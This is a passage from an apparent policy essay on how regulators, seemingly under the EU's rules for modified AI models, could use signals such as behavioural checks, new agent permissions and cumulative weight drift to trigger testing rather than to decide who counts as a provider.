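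Different kinds of change would need different signals. For a fine-tuned model, a short behavioural check is best. For an agent, the signal should be a new permission or connection, and the test should cover the whole agent with its tools. A running total of small L1 distances could show when a model has drifted far enough from its last full review to need another. Very large training runs could go straight to a full test, since they are rare and the firms behind them can afford it.

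The signal should only trigger a test, and should not by itself change the firm's legal status. The one-third rule both selects the modifications that deserve attention and determines who becomes a provider. This forces the Commission to set the threshold high, because a low one would impose paperwork on thousands of small firms. If exceeding it led only to an afternoon of testing, the Commission could set it much lower.

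The Commission could start with the short check before deciding on any limit for the full test. Firms that release fine-tuned models would report the results, along with a capability profile for a sample of the models. After a year, the Commission would know how many models would need the full test under each possible limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues lacked this information when they declined to propose a limit.
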